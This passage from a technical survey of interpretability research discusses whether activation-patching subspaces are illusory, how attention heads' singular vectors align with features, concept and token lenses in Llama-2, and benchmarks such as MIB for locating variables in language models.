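| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Patching a single direction in the MLP had a large effect, even though patching the whole MLP had almost none. Most of that effect vanished without the part of the direction that is disconnected from the MLP's output. GPT-2 Small's MLP has at least 2,304 independent directions that don't affect its output, because its 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 dimensions. In the hidden state, by contrast, the learned direction kept nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part.

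Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about distributed representations. They argue that a good direction can have a disconnected part, since a network's hidden states can have components along directions that its next matrix ignores. In the network with three units, they remove this part from the third unit's direction, and the patch then gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, this result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to unit length, the patch gives 5 again, and so does the corresponding direction for the misleading patch, so this network is too small to settle whether the check works.

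Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. Patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that closing about half of the logit gap is still substantial, because several components usually contribute to the same signal.

The two sides also want a patch to show different things. A dormant pathway is a real property of the network and may be worth knowing about, but a pathway has a role only if the model uses it on ordinary inputs.

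Huang and Hahn have reasonable grounds to think their blocks avoid the problem. Their training objective doesn't reward patching effects, and a misleading partition like the one above would leave blocks that strongly predict each other. They also patched hidden states, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. Singular value decomposition doesn't optimize for patching effects either, but it doesn't make bands independent, so patching one band can produce a combination of values that never occurs on real text.

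### Directions that attention heads compare

Another way to define a subspace is by what part of the model reads from it. An attention head scores two positions with hidden states $r$ and $s$ by computing $r^\top \Omega s$, where $\Omega$ combines its query and key matrices. The singular value decomposition of $\Omega$ splits the score into

$$r^\top \Omega s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(r \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot s).$$

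A term is large when $r$ has a large component along $u_k$ and $s$ has one along $v_k$. Each pair of singular vectors therefore defines a comparison the head makes, whether or not hidden states vary much along those vectors. Millidge and Black had little success reading such matrices as lists of tokens.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, worked out when these pairs match features. In their toy model, 20 features share ten dimensions, and a head must attend when one particular feature is present at the query position and another at the key position. After training, $\Omega$ had a single large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs to detect, each feature pair aligned with its own singular vectors.

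For a single pair, they prove that the left singular vector is

$$u_1 \propto (XX^\top)^{-1} x_1,$$

where $x_1$ is the query feature and the columns of $X$ are all the features that can occur there. If the features are spread evenly over all directions, $XX^\top$ is a multiple of the identity and the match is exact. Suppose instead that the features are $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(\sqrt2, 0)$, and the head looks for the first. Then $XX^\top$ has 4 and 2 on its diagonal, and $u_1$ points along $(1, 2)$, about 18 degrees from the feature. The head has turned away from the crowded horizontal direction to avoid false matches.

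Alignment thus requires that hidden states be sums of features, that the head respond to specific pairs of features, and that the features be spread fairly evenly. When Franco and colleagues made the features' spread about as uneven as they estimate it is in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, which still allows an angle of about 41 degrees.

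Matching several pairs at once also requires perpendicular features, because singular vectors are perpendicular. In the toy model, training moved the features until they were perpendicular. The head must also have enough dimensions, because some features had to share singular vectors when there were more pairs than dimensions. The 20 pairs had different target strengths, which avoided the problem of equal singular values.

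Nobody can check this alignment directly in a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested one of its consequences. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, a few terms of the sum should account for its preference for that token over the others. In the Pythia-160M heads involved in the task with two names, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for this preference by the end of training. Results in GPT-2 were similar in most cases.

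This count may be a little low, because a few large positive terms can add up to the total even when many negative terms partly cancel them. But a separate measure of sparsity showed the same trend, and the sparsity disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, which shows that it depends on the particular directions and not just on the spectrum.

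The largest terms often corresponded to some of the smallest singular values. So even in the matrix that defines what the head compares, a direction's singular value is a poor guide to how much it matters on a given input.

Franco and Crovella also provide some causal evidence in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. They used the same decomposition to pick out small subspaces for each prompt. Intervening on these subspaces affected the model's performance, although the hidden states barely changed direction. Some of the signals they found were responsible for attention sinks in both GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B.

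### Concept and token subspaces

Some attention heads copy text from earlier in a prompt. Researchers at the Bau Lab separated the heads in Llama-2-7b that copy exact tokens from those that copy the meaning of whole words. They built a matrix from the weights of each type. The first, called the token lens, brings out information about exact tokens in a hidden state, and the second, called the concept lens, brings out information about word meaning.

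Feucht, Wallace and Bau, in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested both lenses on analogies. To complete "Greece is to Athens as Poland is to …", they subtracted the hidden state for "Greece" from the one for "Athens", added the one for "Poland", and looked for the nearest word. With unprocessed hidden states, accuracy on countries and capitals was about 50% at best. With the concept lens, it was close to the model's accuracy when prompted with the same questions. For word forms, such as "code" and "coding", the token lens raised accuracy from about 30% to about 80%.

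The same hidden state therefore arranges words both by meaning and by written form, and each arrangement becomes clearer through the heads that copy that kind of information. This is a better basis for calling a subspace "semantic" than a high rank in the spectrum, because it depends on what the heads do. But a lens can stretch or shrink directions as well as select them, so the accuracies don't show that the two kinds of information occupy perpendicular subspaces, or that either kind is absent from the other's subspace.

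### A decomposition anchored on the prediction

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, defines subspaces using both variance and a direction with a known function. The method first removes the hidden state's component along the unembedding row of the model's top-ranked token. Principal component analysis of what is left, across many prompts, gives a small subspace called D. Removing D and repeating the analysis gives a second small subspace, S, and the remainder is called F.

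The number of components comes from the participation ratio of the variances $\lambda_i$,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which equals $k$ when $k$ directions share the variance equally. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the prediction direction, D and S together had fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts that call for a one-token answer. Wider models didn't need more. The count also depends on the prompts, because more varied prompts make the hidden states differ in more ways.

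The prediction direction, which favours the predicted token, was nearly perpendicular to the principal components, so analysing variance alone only partly recovers this organisation. A random direction would also be nearly perpendicular to them, but the result still shows that hidden states do not vary most along the prediction direction.

Disturbing D changed the generated text immediately and often changed how the model approached the task, while disturbing S changed the text several tokens later and did not change the approach. Generation also depended on F, even though F had low variance per direction and a weak effect on the next token.

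These differences partly support using variance to find subspaces. If the prediction direction is nearly perpendicular to the leading principal components, removing it should barely change them, so D is probably close to the ordinary top components. D and S differ only in their variance rank, yet disturbing them had different effects. But some of that difference could come from the components' lengths, because rotating a longer component by the same angle moves the hidden state further.

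### Benchmarks for locating variables

Benchmarks allow a more direct comparison between principal components and other axes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether a method can locate a variable inside a model and intervene on it to change the model's behaviour as expected.

One approach, which learns a mask that selects the most useful axes from a given set, did well with the original coordinates of the hidden state. Replacing those coordinates with principal components or sparse-autoencoder features generally did not improve results, and principal components did very poorly on multiple-choice questions. This result counts against principal components as axes, however they are ordered, because the mask could also pick low-variance ones. Distributed alignment search did best, but it is the only method that trains its directions to match the known variable.

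*MIB* relates its poor results for sparse autoencoders to AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which they did poorly against simple baselines. AxBench tests steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its hidden state. These results are not evidence that principal components steer any better.

Using one set of axes for all hidden states may be part of the problem. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tests a mixture of factor analysers, which divides the hidden states into regions and fits a few directions of variation within each. On RAVEL, a set of questions about entities such as cities, the mixture outperformed principal components and sparse autoencoders by 3 to 16 points. It also beat principal components on multiple-choice questions in Gemma. The method still relies on how hidden states vary, so variance seems to be more informative within a region than across the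 whole space.

Some variables may not fit into any linear subspace. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear transformations achieved substantial improvements in a competition based on the benchmark. For variables that do fit, such as the starting year in GPT-2 Small, the evidence supports subspaces with separate roles, but ranking directions by overall variance only partly finds those subspaces.
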